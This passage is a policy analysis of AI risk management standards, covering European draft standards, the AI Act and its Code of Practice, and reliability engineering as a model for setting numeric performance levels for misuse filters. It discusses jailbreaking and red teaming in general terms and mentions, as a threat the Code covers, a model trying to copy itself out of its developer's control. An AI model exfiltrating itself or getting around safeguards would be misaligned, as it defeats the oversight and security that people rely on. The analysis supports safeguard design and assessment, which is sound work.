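Annex D of the draft EN 18286 matches the draft to ISO/IEC 42001 only by clause heading. It gives no ISO/IEC 42001 counterpart for the strategy for regulatory compliance or for the clause on operation and control. Clause 6 is called "Planning" in both texts, but in ISO/IEC 42001 it contains the risk criteria and the risk assessment. In the European draft, clause 6.1 covers only threats to the quality management system itself, such as a lack of expertise, and a note warns readers not to confuse these with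 the risks of the AI system in clause 8.1. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that relied on the headings might think it had already done its risk assessment, when it had assessed something else.

According to adamleonsmith, the EU's AI Office had already pointed out in May 2024 that the international standard did not completely match the Act as adopted. Another obstacle to using such a standard, the post says, is that a harmonised standard cannot leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as which controls to choose from a list.

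This rule is in tension with prEN 18228. A provider can't choose whichever controls it likes, but it can decide how much risk is acceptable, and that decision usually matters more. JTC 21 could argue that a choice isn't arbitrary if the provider bases it on objective criteria. The Commission will have to decide whether it agrees when it assesses the finished standard.

### How far Article 9 requires providers to go

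Since prEN 18228 sets no level, any limit has to come from Article 9 of the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, and to ensure that the remaining risk was "judged acceptable". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) criticised this wording in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, shortly before the final negotiations.

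They argued that "as far as possible" sets no stopping point, because a provider can always add one more measure. The phrase came from the EU's rules on medical devices, which also say that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The AI proposal copied the phrase but left out this limit.

In 2010 the Commission had already objected to EN ISO 14971, a risk management standard for medical devices, because it treated "as far as possible" much like the British ALARP test and so let manufacturers consider cost. A revised version ruled out economic considerations. The industry group for notified bodies then reported uncertainty about where manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic reasoning in a separate document, which meant that an assessor who read only the risk file would not see why the manufacturer had really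 stopped.

In practice, manufacturers show that their measures match the "state of the art", and assessors accept this as evidence that they have reduced risk as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found the term almost circular, since it is unclear whether standards have to follow the state of the art or define it. They also thought it meant something closer to ordinary good practice than to the most protection technology allows. If so, large companies can change what counts as the state of the art. They gave the example of Google, which announced in January 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept in order to keep up with OpenAI.

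Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness that would weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of precautions and the usefulness lost by taking them, and would resolve any uncertainty in favour of caution. They suggested ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a possible compromise. A reasonableness test can also be stricter than "as far as possible", because it can rule out a system whose risk remains intolerable after the provider has done everything feasible.

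The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 takes up only some of this.

| | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Article 9 as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduction through design | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "As far as technically feasible" |
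| Weighing costs and benefits | Not mentioned | Weigh measures against the system's benefits | Seek an "appropriate balance" when implementing the requirements |

"Technically feasible", like "possible" before it, doesn't mention cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that the phrase would be workable only if the rest of the article brought in reasonableness. The adopted article does so to a degree, through the "appropriate balance" and by covering only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. This partly answers the criticism about cost, but a provider still has to guess how much expense makes a measure unreasonable.

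Read literally, the limit to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate excludes any hazard that neither a design change nor better information could reduce, although the sensible response to such a hazard might be not to sell the system at all. A court might well read the article differently. The Council, which represents the member states, had proposed confining Article 9 to the risks "most likely to occur", which would have been a worse limit for anyone concerned with catastrophes. The adopted article covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks instead.

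Fraser and Bello y Villarino's criticism of "state of the art" still applies. The phrase is now in Article 8, which governs all the requirements for high-risk systems. prEN 18228 defines it in almost the same words they objected to, and adds that it "embodies what is currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology". HSE insists on judging an industry's common practice before accepting it as good practice, but the European definition includes no such check.

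Article 9 would still make a difference to developers A and B if their filters were part of a high-risk system. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor had no requirement to cite against A's 90%. An authority enforcing Article 9 could cite B's filter as evidence that 99.9% is technically feasible and ask A why it stopped at 90%. A would then have to defend its figure, perhaps by arguing that B's method is too new to be generally accepted or that it turns away too many legitimate biologists.

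The comparison works only because B exists. If every developer's filter blocked 90%, the authority would have to show by some other means that a better one was feasible. If the best filter anyone could build stopped half of all attacks, a provider could meet the feasibility requirement by using it. The authority would then have to rely on the word "acceptable", which the Act does not define.

Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance to suit the system's purpose. This is slightly stricter than clause 8.4 of the draft EN 18286, which also allows "other suitable" measures. A provider that chose a purely qualitative measure might satisfy that clause but not Article 9. But the Act, like the draft standard, leaves the thresholds to the provider.

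### Whether a standard for every sector can fix a level

JTC 21 could reply that a standard written for every sector can't set a single acceptable level of risk. The scopes of EN 18286 and the logging draft both state that they are not specific to any sector, and high-risk systems include hiring tools as well as controls for critical infrastructure. Suppose a hiring tool and a system that runs a power grid each make 10,000 decisions a year and get 1% of them wrong. The hiring tool misjudges 100 applicants, which is bad but perhaps tolerable if people review its decisions, while any of the grid system's 100 errors might cause a blackout. A limit strict enough for the grid would ban every hiring tool.

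This is a good argument against a single error rate. It is a weaker argument against any required level, because a standard can fix a rule from which different levels follow. Let *s* be the number of people an accident would kill, *p* its probability in a year, and *L* the largest expected number of deaths a year that society accepts from one hazard. The standard could then require

*p* ≤ *L* / *s*.

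If *L* were 0.01 (an invented figure), an accident that kills one person could have a probability of up to 1 in 100 a year, and one that kills 1,000 people up to 1 in 100,000 a year. To give extra weight to large accidents, as HSE does, the standard could divide *L* by *s*<sup>*a*</sup> instead, with *a* greater than 1. Either rule could apply in any sector where the harm is death.

JTC 21 already does something similar for logs. A table in the logging draft ties additional requirements to the characteristics of a hazardous situation rather than to the sector. If the harm is irreversible, for instance, the provider has to keep its logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. prEN 18228 could set minimum criteria for irreversible harm to many people in the same way, although choosing a defensible figure would be much harder than deciding how long to keep a log.

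A better defence of the drafts is that engineers shouldn't choose *L*. Much of the harm the AI Act covers is interference with fundamental rights, and no formula converts an unfair rejection into a fraction of a death. Fraser and Bello y Villarino regard such judgements as political and doubt that standards bodies, which consist mostly of industry insiders with little experience of human rights, have the legitimacy to make them. On this view, JTC 21 was right to leave *L* out.

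But under the drafts, the provider decides what risk is acceptable, and it has less legitimacy than the committee and a commercial interest in the answer. An annex to the draft EN 18286 recommends but does not require consulting affected people, including on the criteria for acceptable risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted regulators to guide these judgements and affected people to have a say in them. The Commission could do this by issuing guidance or common specifications.

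Comparing different harms is much less difficult for large-scale deaths, since people who disagree about fair hiring can still agree on what counts as a death. They would disagree about *L* and about how much to spend on staying below it, but safety regulators already handle disputes of that kind. prEN 18228 also notes that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for a particular system, which leaves room for narrower documents. The reply about sectors can therefore explain why prEN 18228 contains no number, but it doesn't justify leaving the number out of a standard for one safeguard against one threat.

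## Searching for a performance standard for frontier AI safeguards

Even a stricter prEN 18228 would not apply to the most capable general-purpose models, because the European Commission requested the AI Act standards for high-risk systems. The Commission called them "performance-based" in its request, but the drafts let each provider choose the performance its own system must reach.

The standards discussed so far do not set a required performance level for frontier AI safeguards. Other possible sources are an EU code of practice, guidance from government institutes and industry, and a few international projects. Some of these describe in detail how to test a safeguard, but none specifies how well a filter against dangerous requests must perform.

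### The duties in Articles 55 and 56

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such a risk comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale. It also could significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society. The risk of a model helping people make biological weapons would be a clear example.

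Article 55 gives the providers of these models four main duties: to evaluate the model (including by attacking it themselves), assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reports that these rules applied from 2 August 2025 and that companies had a further year to comply. Article 55 doesn't say how far a provider must reduce a risk, or what makes cybersecurity adequate.

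A provider can show compliance in three ways. Following a harmonised standard would give it a presumption of conformity. Until such a standard exists, it can rely on a code of practice, which the Commission's AI Office must encourage and facilitate under Article 56. A provider that uses neither must persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate.

Article 40 of the AI Act, which mentions general-purpose models alongside high-risk systems, allows the Commission to request a standard for these models (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). But the Commission has apparently not done so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that it wanted to try out the existing code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. For now, frontier models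 have no presumption of conformity under Article 55.

### The Code of Practice and acceptable risk

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code, and published it on 10 July 2025. The Safety and Security chapter is the part relevant to catastrophic risk, and it sets out ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate for showing compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission warns that a signatory that opts out of a chapter loses that chapter's benefits. Even full adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

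CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. It addresses catastrophic risk much more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't avoid considering biological weapons by leaving them out of its objectives.

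For each of these risks, Measure 4.1 requires the developer to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not yet reached. The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why this approach keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests, later improvements in the model, and attackers who get around the safeguards.

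Under Measure 4.2, a developer that does not find the risks acceptable must not proceed until it has made them acceptable, and it may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable requirement.

But the Code does not specify where the tiers should be or how much risk is acceptable. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, and they can do so with terms like "moderate" or "critical". A developer could therefore meet the Code's formal requirements without committing to a numerical probability.

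The tiers also mostly measure what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work. A tier might be defined by a model's ability to guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure. Reaching that tier shows that the developer needs a strong safeguard, but not whether its current safeguard is strong enough. The developer's framework only has to describe in general terms the safeguards that each tier would require.

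The second draft asked signatories to define tiers, where possible, "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*), which would have made developers easier to compare. The final text still requires measurable tiers but has no common scale, so two developers can use the same word for quite different levels of danger.

### Which attackers the safeguards must withstand

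Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards against misuse, such as filters, refusals and restricted access, to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but the Code doesn't define "sufficiently". One example of such pressure is jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into answering a request it should refuse.

The appendices specify how safeguards must be tested in more detail than how well they must perform. The developer must test whether its safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Testers who try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities must be at least as skilled at doing so as the attackers in the relevant risk scenario. The developer writes those scenarios itself, so if the only attackers it imagines are curious students, its testers may not be skilled enough to show what a trained virologist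 could get from the model. The AI Office could, however, object that the scenarios are not appropriate.

The chapter is more exact about theft. Each developer sets a security goal that names the attackers its security must protect against. Under the Code, the goal must at least cover outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These groups already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. The goal must also cover insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out, and any other attackers the developer expects.

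This is the closest thing in the Code to a required level of security. A developer can't choose to defend against a weaker attacker instead, and an assessor could hire a team of about the right size to try to break in. The Code also lists specific measures, such as encryption with at least 256-bit security and checking who can access the model's parameters at least every six months. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

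Even here, the Code doesn't specify how often the defence has to succeed. If one such team in ten could steal the model, the text suggests that the developer hasn't met its goal, since the security measures must protect against that attacker. But no defence is perfect, so an assessor would have to decide how much failure to tolerate.

The Code could have described a minimum attacker for misuse in the same way, perhaps a person with a biology degree, a few months and a modest budget for trying jailbreaks. Agreeing on the details would have been difficult, but the chapter does specify a budget and a head count for thieves, so experts can agree on this kind of description.

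In the earlier example, developer A's filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests and developer B's blocks 99.9%. Under the Code, A would have to explain its 90% to the AI Office in a Model Report, describe the filter's limitations, and compare the risk with the safeguards on and off. The AI Office could cite a recital under which appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. This definition is stricter than the one in prEN 18228, under which generally accepted good practice is enough. As under Article 9, the AI Office could also cite B's filter as evidence that A can do better, but A's 90% would not breach any stated limit.

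### What the Code adds about process and evidence

Much of the rest of the chapter is about the developer's organisation. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts: overseeing how the company manages it, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and giving assurance that the process is adequate. A large developer can satisfy this measure by following a fairly detailed model, but there is no equivalent model for building a robust filter. Under the organisational model, for instance, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development.

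The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds detail on the same subject. It discusses how to interpret Commitment 8, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a checklist for allocating the four responsibilities. It should help a company organise itself, and it gives an assessor something definite to check. A similar document on the meaning of "sufficiently robust" would be more useful for judging a safeguard, but much harder to write.

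The Code is stronger on evidence. It normally requires qualified outsiders to take part in the evaluations. A developer can go without them if its model is similarly safe to or safer than one already judged safe, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A developer generally updates the Model Report for its most capable models every six months, which suits the pace of AI much better than a yearly surveillance audit.

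The AI Office receives these reports almost unredacted, but the public gets at most a summary. An outside assessor should therefore ask the developer for the full Model Report, especially the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which the Code requires the developer to state.

### Guidance from the British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025. They are voluntary, and they deal with exactly the kind of safeguard that A and B use. The developer goes through five steps:

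1. State what the safeguards must achieve and against which attackers.
2. Describe the safeguards it plans to use.
3. Collect evidence that they are sufficient.
4. Plan how to reassess them after release.
5. Argue that the evidence and the plan are good enough.

A performance standard could have much the same structure, but it would mainly need to supply the content of the first step, which the institute leaves to the developer. If A writes that its filter must stop 90% of requests, it can collect excellent evidence that the filter does so, even if that target is too low. The fifth step would at least require A to set out its argument, which a sceptical reader could then challenge.

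The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a second draft of its guidance on managing misuse risk in January 2025. The guidance covers more than the British principles. It starts with predicting how people might misuse a model and goes on to protecting the model from theft, measuring the risk, deciding on release and responding to misuse afterwards. It is also voluntary, and the developer decides how much misuse risk is acceptable.

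NIST's later work is about testing. Pistillo reports that NIST's plan for AI standards listed measurement methods among the subjects that are "urgently needed and ready for standardization". In 2025 NIST began writing zero drafts, which are early texts for standards bodies to develop further, including one on AI testing and evaluation. A common test method would be valuable because, at present, a 99% result at one company may be less impressive than a 95% result at another that attacked its filter harder. Even with a common method, someone would still have to decide which results pass.

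### Industry reports and international projects

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes technical reports on how its members think about risk thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. These reports are probably the best public record of what leading developers regard as normal, and developers can update them quickly. But they come from the companies whose safeguards an assessor has to judge. HSE's warning that a universal practice in an industry may not be good practice therefore applies to them.

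Pistillo, who works at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, proposes that developers first agree through the Forum on a list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model would need before it could do something dangerous. Bodies such as ISO, IEC or NIST would then turn the list into a formal standard. The standard would replace vague thresholds on which observers could reasonably disagree, such as OpenAI's former reference to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. This would be an improvement, but it would standardise only the point at which safeguards are required and leave open how strong they must be.

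ISO/IEC 42119, a series of documents on testing AI, includes a project on red teaming (organised attempts to break a system's defences). Like NIST's work, it is mainly about how to test. An assessor could use it to judge whether a developer's red team worked properly, after checking which parts of the series are finished.

ETSI, the third recognised European standards body, published baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems in 2025 and has since developed them into a European Standard, EN 304 223. This technical standard covers an AI system's life cycle from design to retirement, and its requirements help protect models from theft. But the Commission addressed its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC, so the "EN" label alone does not imply a presumption of conformity. The standard applies to many kinds of AI systems and does not specify what share of attacks a frontier developer's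 defences must withstand.

| Document | Author and status | What it asks for | Required level for a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Independent experts appointed by the Commission; voluntary, confirmed as adequate | Risk tiers, a decision on acceptability, robust safeguards, outside evaluation, clear responsibilities | None for misuse; a minimum attacker for theft, without a success rate |
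| Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards | UK AI Security Institute; voluntary | A stated requirement, evidence, reassessment and an argument | None; the developer states its own |
| Guidance on misuse risk | NIST; second draft of January 2025 | Management of misuse risk from planning to monitoring | None; the developer decides what is acceptable |
| Work on testing standards | NIST; early drafts for standards bodies | Common methods for testing and evaluation | None |
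| Technical reports | Frontier Model Forum; industry guidance | Shared practice on thresholds, safeguards and assessment | None |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | ISO and IEC; parts at different stages | Methods for testing AI, including red teaming | None |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI; European Standard | Baseline cybersecurity over the life cycle | None expressed as a share of attacks withstood |

### Laws that call for standards or audits

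Legislators have begun to require frontier developers to take standards into account, which makes the empty right-hand column more awkward.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. A developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

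The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. These figures define how severe an incident must be for the law to cover it. They don't set a maximum probability for such an incident or a minimum number of attacks that the developer's safeguards must stop.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). As amended, it closely follows California's approach, so developers describe their own safeguards and must then do what they described. Regulators can use this kind of law against a company that promises safeguards that are 99.9% effective and delivers 90%, but much less easily against one that promises only 90%.

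Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether the developer followed its framework, which is ordinary audit work, and whether the framework is good enough. Judging the framework requires a standard to compare it with, and none of the documents in the table supplies one. Unless somebody writes one before 2028, the auditor will have to rely on the developer's own criteria or on professional judgement. Two auditors using their own judgement may disagree about the same filter, and a developer that can choose between them has a reason to prefer the more lenient one.

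The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, raises the same problem but has less legal force. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are all ways of checking, and the companies still need a standard to check against.

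### What *Open Problems* finds missing

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the unresolved questions at each stage of risk management and deliberately proposes no solutions. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the working groups behind the Code, so the paper is partly an insider's account of what the field still lacks.

The paper finds that frontier developers lack the harm-based risk criteria used in other industries. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These capture the possibility of harm but often leave out how many people would attempt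 an attack and how likely they are to succeed. A developer then has trouble justifying any particular strength of safeguard, because it has no accident scenario to work backwards from.

Suppose a regulator decided that a model may contribute to at most one successful attack in 10,000 years (an invented figure). If there were one serious attempt every ten years, and a fifth of the attackers who got past the filter succeeded, a model without the filter would contribute to one successful attack every 50 years. To meet the limit, the filter would have to stop 99.5% of attackers, letting through only one in 200. Each input is very uncertain, but stating them separately lets people see which one they disagree with. A regulator with only a capability threshold would have no way to derive the 99.5%.

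The paper also raises concerns about "marginal risk", the extra risk that a model adds compared with some baseline. Developers use different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases can each pass while the total risk rises by a factor of 1.1<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.6. The paper calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, which an absolute limit on risk would prevent.

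Developers also apply their criteria inconsistently. Some treat reaching a threshold as a reason to stop a release, while others treat it as a reason to strengthen safeguards. Many leave out the safety margin that the Code requires. They usually judge each risk separately, without criteria for deciding whether all the risks together are acceptable. The second set of criteria in prEN 18228 addresses this problem.

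Existing guidance also covers how to collect test results in some detail, but offers little on how much confidence to place in them. If a red team attacks a filter for two weeks and finds nothing, the filter may be strong or the team may be weak. Ziosi and colleagues note that red teams regularly miss failures before release, and that it isn't clear what a developer should do when its evidence of robustness is partial or negative.

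The paper sorts the problems it identifies into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, conflict with established risk management, and poor implementation. It puts the missing link between criteria and harm in the second type, and the inconsistent use of criteria in the third. Better science would help in setting a required level, but developers have also departed from a method that other industries already use. This undermines the common view that a required level must wait for the science to improve.

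### Why nobody has set a level

The most common explanation for the lack of a performance standard is that measurement is immature. Models fail in ways their developers did not predict, and red teaming depends on the skill of the tester. Ziosi and colleagues report that a public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models, so a filter's record against last year's attacks is a poor guide to how it will perform against next year's. A committee that set the standard at 99.5% today would struggle to show that any particular filter meets it.

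This is a serious difficulty, but aviation shows that a regulator can set a performance level before anyone can measure it in service. To show from flight records alone, with 95% confidence, that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, an airline would need about three billion failure-free hours. Engineers instead combine evidence about components. The comparison is limited because attackers, unlike mechanical faults, deliberately look for the weakest point.

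The second explanation is how quickly AI models change. OpenAI published its first frontier safety framework in December 2023, when GPT-4 was its latest public model. Pistillo points out that by January 2025, newer models had well surpassed GPT-4 and shown dangerous abilities that the framework didn't cover. EN 18286 missed its deadline by more than the roughly 13 months between those dates.

Rapid change in AI is a good reason not to prescribe a particular kind of filter, but a weaker reason not to set a required result, because the number of deaths a society will tolerate doesn't change when a new model comes out. The tests would need frequent updates as attackers improve, and standards bodies are bad at this. They could set the required level in the standard and leave the choice of test attacks to an institute that can revise them every few months.

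Secrecy makes the work harder for anyone outside the companies, because a standards committee that can't see the failure data has little basis for choosing a figure. Developers know how their filters fail, but they have good reasons not to publish the details. A list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers, and developers also want to protect their intellectual property. According to Ziosi and colleagues, there is no scientific consensus on how to give outside evaluators deep access without these dangers.

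The Code may gradually change this, because the AI Office now receives test results from every signatory and can compare them. According to the European Commission, the signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code coherently. The best argument for the Commission's decision to wait is that a level based on several years of Model Reports would be easier to defend than one a committee guessed in 2026. The drawback of waiting is that developers will release many more models before 2030, each under its developer's own criteria.

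Commercial interest is the hardest explanation to prove. Developers have a reason to prefer flexible wording, because a required level could delay a profitable release or force them to turn away legitimate customers. That could be why the common scale disappeared from the Code, but the experts may instead have been unable to find a scale that worked for four very different risks. The published texts don't show which explanation is right.

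Companies can also gain from a clear performance level. It would protect a careful developer from being undercut by a careless one, and the careful developer would know when it had done enough. OpenAI said in its economic blueprint of January 2025 that it supported the development of standards and safeguards, but general support is easy to give. Stronger evidence of support would be a developer naming a figure for its own misuse filter and asking the AI Office to hold its competitors to it.

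Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers have to meet it. Measurement, speed and secrecy all make a similar decision harder for AI, but they don't determine who should make it. At present, the standards bodies, the Code and the American laws all leave the decision to the company developing the AI, which under the American laws makes it in a published framework.

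## Writing and testing a performance criterion for a safeguard

Some older industries specify in numbers how well a protective device must work. Designers of industrial shutdown systems state the probability that a system will fail when it is needed, and makers of safes state how many minutes a safe will resist a burglar with specified tools. Either measure could be adapted to a filter against requests for help with biological weapons, but the one used for safes fits better.

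### Failure on demand

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics, such as the sensors, controller and valves that close a pipeline when the pressure gets too high. Engineers give each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that people rarely need, the level sets a band for the average probability that it fails on demand. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists the bands, and the last column below gives the equivalent share of attacks that a filter would have to stop.

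| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 90% to 99% |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 99% to 99.9% |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% |

Developer A's filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests and just misses SIL 1, which requires a probability of failure below 1 in 10. Developer B's filter blocks 99.9%, which puts it at the top of SIL 2. According to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, nobody may claim under the standard that a function fails less often than once in 100,000 demands.

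The comparison makes both developers look better than they should, because these bands apply only to functions that face at most one demand a year. For functions that face more, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and even SIL 1 requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If every dangerous request counts as a demand, B's filter fails ten times a year, which is more than 100 times the SIL 1 limit.

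One could instead count each serious attacker as one demand. Such attackers may appear only once in several years, in which case the table applies again, but 99.9% would have to be the share of attackers that the filter stops. An attacker who can try ten times has about a 1% chance of getting past B's filter at least once, so B would stop only about 99% of such attackers. Anyone writing a percentage into a standard therefore has to decide first what it is a percentage of, such as attempts or attackers.

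Calculations can also mislead when a safeguard has redundant parts. The 61508 Association works through a pressure-protection system with three sensors and two valves, either of which can close the line. The first calculation gives a risk reduction of 777, meaning the system fails on one demand in 777. Stricter assumptions about failures that hit several sensors at once lower this to 717, and allowing for imperfect maintenance tests lowers it to 295. The yearly valve test, for example, does not check for leaks. Internal leaks make up 15% of valve failures in the data used, so engineers can count on the test to reveal only 85% of valve failures.

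The two valves back each other up, but the example assumes that 10% of valve failures affect both at once. By the example's formula, these shared failures account for about nine-tenths of the pair's probability of failure. The same can happen when a developer puts one filter on users' requests and another on the model's answers. If each filter misses one attack in 1,000 and they fail independently, both miss the same attack one time in a million. If a tenth of the misses have a cause that affects both, they miss together about one time in 10,000, or 100 times as often.

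The figures for valves come from records of how often valves break. Software doesn't wear out, and IEC 61508 treats all its failures as "systematic", since an input that makes a program fail will make it fail every time. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that software inherits the SIL of the function it serves, and with it a required reliability, but the standard doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that reliability for the software. It recommends development methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood think the demonstration should be routine and know of very few cases in which it has been done properly. An assessor who sees a SIL on a product that contains software should therefore ask whether anyone measured the software's failure rate.

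### What a clean test proves

Measuring a failure rate is simple if the trials are independent. Suppose a filter misses a share *p* of dangerous requests. The chance that it stops all of *n* test requests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After a clean test, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

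*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

B needs about 3,000 test requests without a miss to support its claim of 99.9%, while A needs about 30 to support its claim of 90%. At 99% confidence, the factor of 3 becomes 4.6, so B would need about 4,600. Ladkin and Littlewood's table for safety software contains the same numbers.

A single miss doesn't have to defeat the claim, but it makes the test longer. With one miss the bound is about 4.7/*n*, so B would need 4,700 requests, or 6,300 with two misses. The tester should fix the test's length and the permitted number of misses beforehand. Otherwise a developer can keep testing until the results happen to look good.

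A filter also has to be much better than the standard to pass reliably. One that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 requests without a miss. One that misses 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, still fails about one test in four. A longer test that permits a few misses would be fairer to developers.

Published tests of AI safety rarely go into such detail. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Of these, 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. A filter that catches all 50 dangerous requests in a test could still miss nearly 6% of such requests in general.

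Ladkin and Littlewood attach conditions to the formula, and two of them would often not hold for an AI filter. The first is that the testers must detect every failure. If graders recognise only half of the harmful answers, B needs 6,000 clean results instead of 3,000. The second is that the inputs in the test must have exactly the same distribution as the inputs in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a similar distribution isn't good enough. For a filter, this condition is by far the harder to meet, because an attacker chooses the inputs.

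### Why aviation doesn't test its way to one in a billion

Some safety targets are too strict to verify by testing, even when there is no attacker. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider flight software that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this target would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

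They also examine two possible shortcuts. One is to remove bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Proving that a particular set of versions is independent enough would take about as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system.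 Butler and Finelli conclude that society must choose between two options they dislike, accepting a reliability low enough to measure or giving up on proving reliability by experiment.

Aviation regulators therefore approve software largely on how developers produce it. The main document is DO-178C, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts as one way to comply with its rules. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes the document's five levels, which range from A, for software whose failure could kill many people and destroy the aircraft, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Each level has objectives for specifying requirements, designing, coding, tracing each piece of the work to a requirement, and verifying the result.

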